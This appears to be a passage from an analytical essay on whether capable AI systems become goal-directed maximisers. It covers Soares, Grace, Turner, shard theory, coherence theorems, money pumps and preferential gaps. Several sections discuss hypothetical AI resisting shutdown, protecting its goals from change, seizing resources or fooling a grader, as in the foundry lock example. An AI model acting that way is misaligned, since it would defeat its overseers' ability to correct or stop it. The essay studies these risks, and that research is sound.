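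If this reply is right, today's models are weak evidence for either side. The reply also relies heavily on the claim that every general, autonomous agent resembles a maximiser, and some general agents already exist. A critic in the same exchange observed that people and large organisations reshape the world without looking like paperclip maximisers. He added that people who care only about wealth don't seem to own dramatically more than people who care about it a good deal and also play golf. The proponent answered that people do gain power to the extent that they pursue it single-mindedly, but neither offered data.

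The two sides came closer to agreeing about refusals. People often won't lie even when a lie would serve their goals and nobody would find out, and a person who would never commit murder can still get rich. The case for treating an agent as a maximiser of future outcomes is weaker when its preferences about its own immediate actions are strong enough to override its preferences about those outcomes. Such a refusal also removes plans from the search before the agent scores them. It protects people only if it covers the right plans, which the 50-kilogram limit on the cauldron did not.

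### Long projects and steady aims

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, defended the link between an AI's ability to complete long projects and its tendency to steer consistently toward outcomes in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the "behaviourist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside the machine. It would make sense to talk about a blender's goals if it ejected oranges, crawled off to fetch apples and plugged itself back in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, since it gets there however its opponent plays.

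Soares claims that being good at long tasks and wanting things are almost the same fact. Long projects involve many surprises, and a system that shifts to a new target at each one won't finish. He adds that the target needn't be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. A system that has become very good at removing obstacles may be pursuing a similar mix of goals, and an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle to them. Soares calls his post vague, and he concedes that he offers even less argument for the claim about targets.

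Critics replied that language models already fit his definition in a harmless way. If someone asks a model how to achieve X, it proposes methods and works round obstacles, and if they then ask for Y, it works towards Y. The user sets the goal through the prompt and can change it. The dangerous case requires a goal that the user didn't choose and can't easily change or detect, and the behaviourist definition doesn't distinguish this case from the harmless one.

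Soares's defenders answered that nobody can get a complete plan for a hard project in advance and then check it. A research programme branches with every experimental result, as a chess game does with every move, so the system has to keep reasoning as results come in. But a person can also ask for the best next step at each point. One critic described an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Such an AI might learn to aim at good ratings and never acquire a six-month goal. It could still go to extremes by finding strange ways to impress the rater, but it would plan any damage only as far ahead as the next rating. It's unclear whether this training can compete with training on the final result, which is slow and expensive.

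Soares's argument is about persistence and has less bearing on extremes. A chess program that always reaches checkmate gains nothing from a more extravagant checkmate. A system that reliably gets a novel written strongly pursues a finite goal. To produce an outcome like the flooded workshop, the system must also value more of the outcome without limit, or keep using resources to make success slightly more certain. A reader's review of Soares's post adds that a system could want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict. Such a system is also strongly goal-directed, but has a better objective.

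### What "goal-directed" covers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "goal-directed" covers several things. In the strictest sense, a goal-directed system is an expected utility maximiser, which under many utility functions has a reason to control anything that could help, and that is nearly everything. In a looser sense, a system pushes towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to get more of it. Grace argues that economic demand might produce only the looser kind, while the argument for catastrophe needs something near the strict kind.

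Grace calls the looser systems pseudo-agents, and notes that every physical system is one, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any machine has. A thermostat is near the bottom of the range of pseudo-agents, and a thermostat that also works the windows is a little higher. Near the top, a system might rebuild the house, buy research and found a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. People are somewhere in between. Grace thinks many useful systems could be less like maximisers than people are. Her example is a robot that tidies a house using an enormous number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It doesn't search for ways to tidy, so it won't come up with a strange one, and nothing in it pushes it to become more consistent.

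If a maximiser causes trouble whenever its goal is slightly wrong, buyers may prefer a system that maximises less. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. In her picture, an AI running a retailer would act like a person trying to make it profitable, forecasting demand and making strategic plans, but would not invent technology to control customers' brains.

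Her opponents replied that the answer depends on how hard the task is. Fixed responses might be enough to drive a car across town. But a system that succeeds where humanity has failed, such as in preventing every disease, must find methods nobody has found, and many of those will involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election harmlessly, but once the other party has one too, the task becomes beating a rival AI. They added that buyers can avoid only the harms they notice in time. They also admitted that their view of which tasks are hard enough to be dangerous rests on intuition.

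This is a good answer to the robot made of fixed responses, which can't do anything its designers didn't foresee. It's weaker against the looser kinds of goal-directedness that go beyond fixed responses, because a new route can be ordinary, like a drug from an unfamiliar class of compounds. A hard task widens the set of plans the system searches, which makes an unforeseen plan more likely, but we would need further reasons to expect that plan to be extreme.

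Grace also doubts that a learned objective would be badly wrong. Yudkowsky argued that leaving one thing out of a utility function, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares such an omission to drawing a face without a nose, which a child might do from memory but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do.

The mathematics supports her if the errors are small everywhere. Let U be the true score and U′ the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. U′ may overrate its top-ranked option by up to ε and underrate the truly best option by up to ε, so choosing by U′ loses at most 2ε of true value. If scores run from 0 to 100 and ε is 1, the loss is at most 2 points.

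Suppose a learned score is off by at most 1 on all but one of a billion options, and it gives the remaining option, which is worthless, the highest score, 500. Ten options picked at random will almost certainly not include it, but a complete search for the highest score will always pick it. A face generator produces typical faces, so its results are weak evidence about what a search for the top score would find. Proponents therefore asked what the image that scores highest as a face would look like, and didn't expect it to look human.

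### Searching for a high grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, bases his objection on this difference between producing a good plan and searching for the highest-scoring one. He argues that extreme solutions come from a particular design, in which one component proposes plans solely to get high grades from another. Suppose the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield. The proposer then succeeds with any plan that gets a mistakenly high grade, even one that yields no diamonds and merely confuses the people whose judgement the grader copies. Turner concludes that the proposer's goal is high grades rather than diamonds, so its failure to make diamonds should not be surprising.

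He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard. In one version, the child cares most about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates him higher when he spends time near the teacher. Later he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, makes his mental model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. In the other version, the child cares about working hard. He hears his friends discussing a video game before class, foresees that he'll be distracted, and walks away to ask someone about a maths problem.

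The second child still plans, and he still judges some plans better than others. Turner accepts this kind of planning, such as when a person thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He objects to an agent whose main or only aim is the grade itself, or one that tries to rank every possible plan. Ranking every plan means grading the most misleading ones, and Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader able to withstand a proposer as clever as itself. A sensible planner considers a few plans and avoids lines of thought likely to deceive it, because being deceived gets it less of what it wants.

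A commenter gave the example of a language model asked to write a 600-token essay praising a company, where a token is a word or part of one. A model writing in the usual way will produce a normal essay, but a search through all possible essays for the one to which the model assigns the highest probability might return the word "good" 600 times. This was a prediction that he hadn't tested. If Turner is right, a system can pursue diamonds or hard work quite strongly without being drawn to the equivalent of the essay that repeats "good".

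Another commenter replied that Turner's framing only moves the conflict from inside the AI to between the AI and the programmer. In Turner's preferred design, the AI wants diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from how the programmer understands them. If so, the AI may find a way to make diamonds that it considers wonderful but the programmer considers an exploit. On this view, Turner's real complaint is about simple graders that are never updated and have to evaluate an enormous range of plans.

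The example of molecular smiley faces supports the reply. An AI whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible, and which counts a crystal of any size, would make diamond dust for the same reason. It has no separate grader and isn't trying to fool anyone.

Still, Turner's distinction changes which errors matter. The diamond-valuing AI gets something that fits its own concept of diamond, so the harm comes from flaws in that one concept. An AI that aims for high grades can exploit any weakness in the grader, including weaknesses that have nothing to do with diamonds. Turner doesn't claim that his alternative is safe whatever the AI values, and he says the second child would be deadly if that child's values were bad.

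Turner's critics also doubt that a powerful system could get by with so little search. People consider only a few plans at a time, and they still fall into cults and talk themselves into terrible ideas. An AI that matched the output of a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and would meet dangerous ideas just as often. It might also be outcompeted by an AI that someone built to search harder. Turner replies that exhaustive search wastes effort, since the agent must spend part of its time defending its own judgement against the plans it generates. The disagreement is about how much search the best practical planners do, which neither side has measured.

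### Goals that depend on context

Turner's example draws on shard theory, which he helped to develop. The theory treats values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. The friends' conversation activates the child's interest in games, and the thought of the classroom activates his wish to do well. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* finds it much more plausible that intelligent systems have values like these than permanent ultimate goals. It also asks for evidence about which training environments make a system's preferences consistent, and how strongly.

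One essayist has extended this view to every AI agent that current training methods produce. He writes utility as U(outcome, context) and calls an agent "monomaniacal" if its utility function never changes with context. Yudkowsky used the word for an agent that wants few things, so his reply about staples and clocks doesn't answer this objection. The number of things an agent wants doesn't determine whether those wants change with context. An agent could want a thousand things and want the same thousand in every context.

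The essayist supports his view by counting possible scoring functions. Suppose there are 10 possible states of the world and 5 contexts, and each state receives one of 2 scores. A function that ignores context assigns 10 scores, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, of them. A function that can depend on context assigns 50 scores, so there are 2^50. Only about one in a trillion of these ignores context, and the proportion shrinks rapidly as the world gets larger. He argues that because training starts from a network with random settings, agents begin with a heavy bias towards goals that vary with context.

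As with Yudkowsky's counting argument about smiles, the result depends on the learner's biases, which may favour rules that treat many contexts alike. A network that learned each context separately could hardly learn anything. The count shows that consistency needs an explanation, but not whether training provides one.

The essayist argues that training doesn't give a system an implicit objective. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching state D, and the best route runs from A through B and C. One agent wants D throughout and works out the route. Another wants B when it's at A, C when it's at B, and D when it's at C. Both make the same moves, so they get the same reward. In an unfamiliar state, the first agent would presumably still head for D, while the second might do almost anything.

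Soares's argument about obstacles applies here. If the developers sometimes block the way from B to C, the agent that wants D can look for another route, while the agent that wants C is stuck unless it has learned a response to that particular blockage. The more varied the obstacles in training, the more the reward favours an agent with a stable goal. But an agent with enough learned responses could do equally well on every obstacle in training, and training does not determine what either agent does beyond those obstacles. The essayist infers that a superintelligence would tend to change its goals, and perhaps undo its own work, as it pushed the world into unfamiliar states, and that no one could confidently predict a takeover.

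### A morning agent and an afternoon agent

In a hypothetical foundry, an AI has 100 tonnes of steel and wants nails in the morning and spoons in the afternoon. In each period it searches hard for ways to raise a score that counts only that product. In the morning it turns all the steel into nails. If it can reach the town's railings and water pipes, it melts those too, because it has no reason to stop when only nails count. In the afternoon it melts the nails and makes spoons. It goes to an extreme in both periods, even though its goal changes completely at noon.

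Does the morning agent try to control the afternoon agent? Suppose it could lock the nails away where the afternoon agent can't get at them, and that building the lock would cost 5 tonnes of production. Its score then depends on what the morning goal counts:

| What the morning goal counts | Tonnes without a lock | Tonnes with a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Nails that exist at noon | 100 | 95 |
| Nails that exist at midnight | 0 | 95 |

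An agent that cares about how many nails there are at noon has no use for the lock. It would resist being switched off at eleven but not at twelve. An agent that cares about how many there are at midnight builds the lock, or finds a way to stop its goal from changing, even if it isn't sure what the afternoon agent will do. If the afternoon agent melts everything with probability p, the expected number of nails without a lock is 100(1 − p), so the lock is worth building whenever p is above 5%.

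The morning agent also has to foresee the change and regard it as a loss. Its deeper aim might be to do whatever suits the time of day, so that the switch at noon is part of its plan. The essayist suggests something like this, that a superintelligence might want to preserve the way its values vary with context. Arbital's preference framework, a fixed rule that swaps one utility function for another, also covers this case.

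The example shows the difference between two claims that are often conflated. The first is that a strong search over an incomplete score produces extremes. The score only has to stay the same during the search, so this can happen even if the AI's goal changes with context. The second is that an AI will resist correction, protect its goal and take lasting control, which requires a goal that extends beyond the situation that produced it. Showing that an AI's goals change with context therefore weakens only the second claim.

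Even the second claim has exceptions. Pursuing a short-lived goal can cause permanent harm. If the morning agent melts the pipes that supply a hospital, the patients are still in danger after its goal changes at noon. The same resources can also be useful for successive goals, so control over them can outlast any one goal. If the morning agent seizes an iron mine that is useful before noon, the afternoon agent inherits it and has good reason to keep it.

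When both goals extend to midnight, the two agents could save steel by agreeing to share it. An agent that kept this agreement would act much as if it had one fixed objective covering both nails and spoons. But the morning agent isn't there in the afternoon to hold its successor to the agreement. Proponents of coherence arguments think losses like the resources used on the lock push capable agents towards a single consistent set of preferences. Grace also describes a force that pulls weakly goal-directed systems in that direction.

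### Putting the context into the outcome

A proponent can argue that the foundry's AI had a single objective all along, if outcomes include when things happen. Let V be the tonnes of nails made before noon plus three times the tonnes of spoons made after noon. V includes both goals and never changes.

But an agent that maximised V would behave differently. Suppose that melting nails down wastes half the steel. The switching agent makes 100 tonnes of nails and then 50 tonnes of spoons, which gives V = 100 + 3 × 50 = 250. A V-maximiser leaves the steel alone until noon and makes 100 tonnes of spoons, which gives V = 300. The switching agent never does this, because in the morning it doesn't care about spoons. V, which adds the time of day to the outcome, therefore predicts the switching agent's behaviour wrongly.

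Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has proved. The switching agent, for example, maximises a function that scores 1 for every day on which the AI does exactly what the switching agent would do at each moment, and 0 for every other day. A rock likewise maximises a function that rewards lying still.

A function that scores whole days by how well they match the AI's behaviour predicts nothing, because an observer can't write it down without already knowing what the AI does, including when it first comes across a lock. An observer who assumes instead that the AI wants as many nails as possible at midnight can infer that it will build a lock, although no one has seen it build one. The observer can also expect it to melt the railings and to resist a shutdown both before and after noon.

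The claim that a strongly goal-directed system has an implicit objective is empty if any function that fits the system's behaviour counts as an objective. To be substantial, it must mean that a function of some limited description of the world, such as how much of something exists at a certain date, predicts the system's choices even in situations nobody has yet observed. Edge instantiation needs the substantial version because it predicts what a system will do with options it has never had. That version can be partly true. A simple function might predict most of a system's choices in familiar settings but few elsewhere, and the range of settings in which it predicts well can differ between systems.

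## Coherence theorems and what they leave open

If a simple function predicts what a system will do in new situations, the system has an implicit objective in a meaningful sense. Coherence arguments give a reason to expect that such functions describe capable agents, because inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. These arguments draw on several theorems, the best known of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

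### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern consider an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities, such as a 90% chance of a full cauldron and a 10% chance of an empty one. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
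- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and keep Y when the chance of Z is high enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is and however the coin is weighted.

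An agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four.

The numbers come from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers a full cauldron to a half-full one and a half-full one to an empty one. Give the full cauldron a utility of 1 and the empty one 0. If the agent is indifferent between a half-full cauldron for certain and a 60% chance of a full one, with an empty one otherwise, then the half-full cauldron gets 0.6. The same procedure gives every other outcome its number. The numbers still represent the same preferences if we double them all or add a million to each. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes the agent likes, and none of them is about losing anything.

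The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, does deal with losses. It applies to an agent that doesn't know the true state of the world and follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under suitable conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

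For example, a farmer has to plant before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. Rice yields 10 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, millet does the reverse, and barley yields 6 either way. Barley is undominated and is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of a wet summer between 40% and 60%. If barley yields only 4, a coin toss between rice and millet beats it, just as a coin toss beat the (4, 4) option earlier, and no probability of a wet summer makes barley the best choice. The theorem supplies probabilities for the farmer, but it takes the yields, and therefore the farmer's objective, as given.

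### Money pumps

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the link to AI in 2007 and 2008. He claimed that a system can represent its preferences by a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it waste resources. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. He expected AI systems to find these vulnerabilities in their own code and remove them.

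Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example with pizza. Suppose you prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. You are about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and you pay a penny to have pineapple instead. Someone then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and you accept each time. You end up with mushroom again and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean charges a job candidate $20 for each swap between three contracts, so the candidate has lost $60 by the time they get the original contract back.

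An agent can also lose without going in a circle. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice trades fruit at rates that don't fit together:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 8 | 1 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Without the trades, she would have three more apples and the same number of oranges. She is worse off however much she likes oranges, as long as she likes apples at all. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget, similarly has to behave as though he puts one consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea repellent and never thinks of a number. If no price fits his choices, he could have saved more people with the same money, apart from complications with very large items. This is the clearest argument that choices can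 imply an objective nobody wrote down.

The axiom that yields the strangest pump is independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of getting nothing to 0, the first preference requires

u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m),

and the second requires 0.45 · u($5m) > 0.5 · u($1m), which is the same inequality reversed. Yudkowsky exploits this with a switch. In a minute, a fair coin will decide whether you play at all. If you do, you get the certain million with the switch at A, or the 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss you face a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move it to B. The coin lands in your favour, you now prefer the certain million, and you pay another penny to move it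 back.

The argument about AI then has three steps:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky notes that nothing in his essay would count as a proof to a mathematician, and that he doesn't know how to demonstrate the complete class theorem simply. He also says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he adds that a machine much cleverer than we are will look coherent to us, because we won't notice whatever incoherence is left.

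### Preferences over whole histories

Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is true of everything, since any behaviour maximises a function that scores whole histories by how well they match it. His examples are a robot whose motors follow random numbers and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither seems to want anything, and nobody can exploit either. The traveller who pays to go round the Bay Area may have wanted the round trip, so she isn't necessarily making a mistake.

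Shah thinks the danger must therefore come from some extra premise. He accepts that people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he considers this a claim about people, which no theorem establishes. He applies the same reasoning to the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and one entry is changed so that it wrongly approves a history in which he stubs his toe, the result is a stubbed toe. Errors become disastrous only with particular kinds of functions, such as those that score a broad feature of the world and always favour more of it. Edge instantiation needs a function of that kind, and showing that an agent's behaviour can be represented by a utility function doesn't guarantee one.

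Yudkowsky answered that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He said almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalize policies that run in circles, and evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A commenter split this answer into two claims. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, which might be true because developers reward outcomes. The second is that an agent that cares about outcomes and is very good at getting them will be consistent about them. He said coherence arguments support only the second. To show why caring about outcomes matters, he described a class of teenagers in a pretend stock market who don't care about the fake money and only want to make the prices funny numbers, so anyone could easily profit from them. Another commenter replied that those teenagers would soon run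 out of fake money, and the pupils who traded coherently would then set the prices.

The reply is about the market, though, and the joking pupils stopped affecting it without becoming coherent. Competition could affect AI systems in the same way if developers replace those that waste resources, but it would favour only coherence about the resources that the competition rewards.

### Coherence over time

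Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, went further and doubted that coherence can be defined for real behaviour. The axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences, at a single moment, between lotteries with known probabilities. An observer of a real agent sees a sequence of actions, which the agent takes without knowing much of the world. Ngo considered two ways to extend the definition to such behaviour.

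If the agent has preferences over states, meaning snapshots of the world at an instant, the paid round trip counts as incoherent, as Yudkowsky intended. But some sensible goals do too. Someone who wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years can't tell from any single snapshot whether the goal has been met. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

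The agent might instead have preferences over trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. These goals now make sense, but so does every possible sequence of actions, for Shah's reason. Preferences over states only partly avoid this problem. An agent that is indifferent between all states is coherent whatever it does, and so is one with sufficiently odd beliefs about what its actions will cause. A real traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since she is at least older, so an observer can call her incoherent only by deciding that such differences don't matter.

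One commenter proposed fixing this by grouping together all the trajectories that no optimisation process in our world would ever distinguish, and defining preferences over the groups. No developer or rival cares which random sequence of twitches a robot produces, so a utility function over the groups can't single one out, and the theorem constrains behaviour again. Ngo replied that the argument then rests on which goals are likely, and that coherence doesn't help much in establishing that. That seems right, though the proposal does identify the relevant facts, which are the differences that a developer's training process responds to.

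Objectives that developers revise over time raise a further problem. The post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that money pumps assume preferences that stay the same between trades, or change only in a specified way. Suppose a company retrains its shopping assistant twice in a month, so that the assistant prefers pineapple to mushrooms in the first week, onions to pineapple in the second and mushrooms to onions in the third. It makes the same trades and loses the same penny, though no version had circular preferences. The company can't remove the loss by making any single version more coherent. A version that foresaw its replacement might try to bargain with its successor, like the morning and afternoon agents in the foundry, but only if it cared what happened after it was replaced.

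### Preferential gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of the argument. In his view, there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies, and neither does Leonard Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Arguments about betting show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness.

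Thornley argues that completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent has to choose something, because it rules out preferential gaps. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can persist when one option improves slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar.

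A money pump can exploit gaps in your preferences. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You swap them for the album, which you don't consider any worse, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which you don't consider any worse than the album. You have lost a dollar, even though you knew in advance which swaps would be offered.

But you didn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a rule that you never choose an option if you have already turned down one you strictly prefer to it. Under this rule, you may take the album, but then you must keep it. You didn't prefer the egg to the album, so keeping the album doesn't go against your preferences.

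He also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would never have turned X down.

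Giving up completeness also undermines the case for the other three axioms. Gustafsson has money pumps or related arguments for all four, but his arguments for those three assume that preferences are complete.

Shah found Thornley's definition too narrow, because every theorem has assumptions and an English summary can't list them all. He offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent assigns to every pair of possible worlds the amount it would pay to move from one to the other, and no sequence of moves that returns it to its starting point costs it money overall, then it can't have circular preferences. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is far less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader complains instead that critics who know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem miss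 the ones that derive probabilities rather than assume them. That's fair to some critics, but it doesn't answer Thornley, because the complete class theorem, which does derive probabilities, also needs complete preferences. Shah didn't dispute this. He and Thornley still disagreed mostly about whether anyone had made a mistake by leaving completeness out.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the claim as a precise conjecture: in a game with any number of turns, every strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated. It then gives a counterexample in which a whole number is hidden. You can refuse to play and get nothing, or name a number. You lose if you name the hidden number and win otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number you name might be the hidden one. Yet no expected utility maximiser refuses, because with infinitely many numbers, some number is always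 unlikely enough to be the hidden one that naming it is worth the risk. The example depends on there being infinitely many numbers. With a thousand numbers, and a loss as bad as a win is good, naming one at random has a positive average payoff whichever number is hidden, so refusing is dominated. I therefore put little weight on this example for real AI systems, and much more on Thornley's gaps.

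Thornley's rule can lead to bad outcomes when offers are unexpected. A commenter imagined a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and stays single because the rule forbids her to accept any of them. If she has no preference between marriage and being single, she hasn't followed a dominated strategy, though few people would want to be in her position. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming. An AI working on a long and unpredictable project wouldn't know that.

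### How much pressure there is

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the fullest philosophical treatment of the argument as a prediction about AI. He rejects it, but for partly different reasons. He suspects, without defending the claim, that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour. His objection is instead that nobody has a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. That looks strange, but it doesn't guarantee the agent a loss. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering would behave this way.

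He also doubts that an advanced AI would avoid every possible exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular. Companies keep the procedure, so either circular preferences rarely harm them much or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. A weakness that nobody exploits is harmless, and an adversary can exploit an AI by lying to it or threatening it even if its preferences are perfect.

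Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers could spend improving the AI in other ways, and computing the best choice in a detailed model of the world is intractable. An AI whose preferences run in a circle even has a reason to leave its successor's preferences inconsistent, because a successor that lacks one link in the circle will pay to get something its maker thinks is worse. Bales concludes that coherence at most pushes AI systems towards approximate expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them.

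Against Shah, Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent can be incoherent even when its behaviour has some consistent explanation. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then takes $1 off by giving up everything except evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 used to buy. That exact sequence maximizes some utility function. But if the assistant prefers more gym access and more money, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

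She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically today, but we should expect the arguing couple to drive off eventually.

Grace guesses that an agent that resolved its conflicts would resemble its old self but waste less. If it had been indifferent to trading a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, it would probably settle on a rate of about 12, and it wouldn't gain unrelated desires. It would pursue its aims more forcefully because it would no longer undo its own work. She can't tell how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) argues that the pressure changes an agent without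 outside help only if the agent detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, wants to become coherent because of the loss, and can alter its own preferences. The pressure wouldn't affect an AI with nothing like preferences.

The red balls also show how coherence might lead towards an extreme. Suppose a red ball costs 11 blue ones. Before its reform, the agent didn't mind whether it bought any, and it might have ended up with a mixture. After settling on a fixed rate of 12, it gains from every purchase and spends all its blue balls on red ones. At a price of 13 it would buy none. The linear proxy for the four goods behaves the same way. But the agent could also remove the inconsistency by letting its rate fall as it acquires red balls, in which case it would stop buying somewhere in the middle, and the money pump gives no reason to prefer one reform to the other.

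### When a utility function predicts something

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes a way to make the conclusion informative again. It accepts Shah's proof but considers whether modelling a system as an expected utility maximiser is useful, rather than whether it is possible. Such a model may make prediction quicker. Anyone who wants to guess a chess program's next move does better to think about how to win than to work through its code by hand. The model may also allow a shorter description, though not for the twitching robot. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the entire world and looks up a utility for every possible twitch. On this account, a system is goal-directed when the best or shortest prediction of its behaviour treats it as maximising a utility function.

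Shah replied that the quicker-prediction version proves too much. Many people who don't understand computers predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop is trying to do something, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez's shorter-description version handles this case better, since it doesn't depend on who is predicting. A second commenter agreed that the definition picks out roughly the right systems but doubted its usefulness. They argued that to find out whether a utility function gives the best prediction of a new AI, someone has to work out what the AI would do, and can then check directly whether it would deceive people.

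However, the definition does fit the substantive meaning of an implicit objective, and it makes the question one of degree. Measurements of how consistently real models choose can help answer that question, which no measurement could do for representability alone.

Even a system that passes Fernandez's test might have a harmless utility function. Bales makes the same point about the argument's final step, where an observer is free to stipulate both the probabilities and the utilities. Predicting anything requires limits on which utility functions an AI is likely to have. Bales mentions the possibility of a function that gives 1 for every game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Goals like this, which cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy, would give an AI reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. They are also the goals most likely to send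 a strong search to an extreme. The case for expecting them has to come from how people train AI systems.

### Coherent agents without extremes, and extremes without coherence

The four axioms don't determine whether an agent filling a cauldron will build spare machines. Suppose an agent satisfies all four and assigns a utility of 1 to a full cauldron in an ordinary workshop, 0 to an empty cauldron, and 0.9 to a full cauldron in a workshop crammed with machines, because it mildly dislikes the clutter. As before, pouring four buckets succeeds with probability 99.9%, and building spare machines raises that to 99.99%. Building them has an expected utility of 0.9999 × 0.9, or about 0.9, against 0.999 for pouring alone, so the agent pours four buckets and stops.

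If the agent doesn't mind the machines at all, it builds them. It does so only when the utility it assigns to the crowded workshop is above about 0.9991, so a very slight dislike is enough to prevent this plan. An agent with that dislike and one without it are both coherent, and neither can be money-pumped. A proponent can fairly answer that an imperfect objective is likely to omit the clutter and so give the crowded workshop a utility of exactly 1. But that is a claim about what objectives omit, and the coherence theorems give no support for it.

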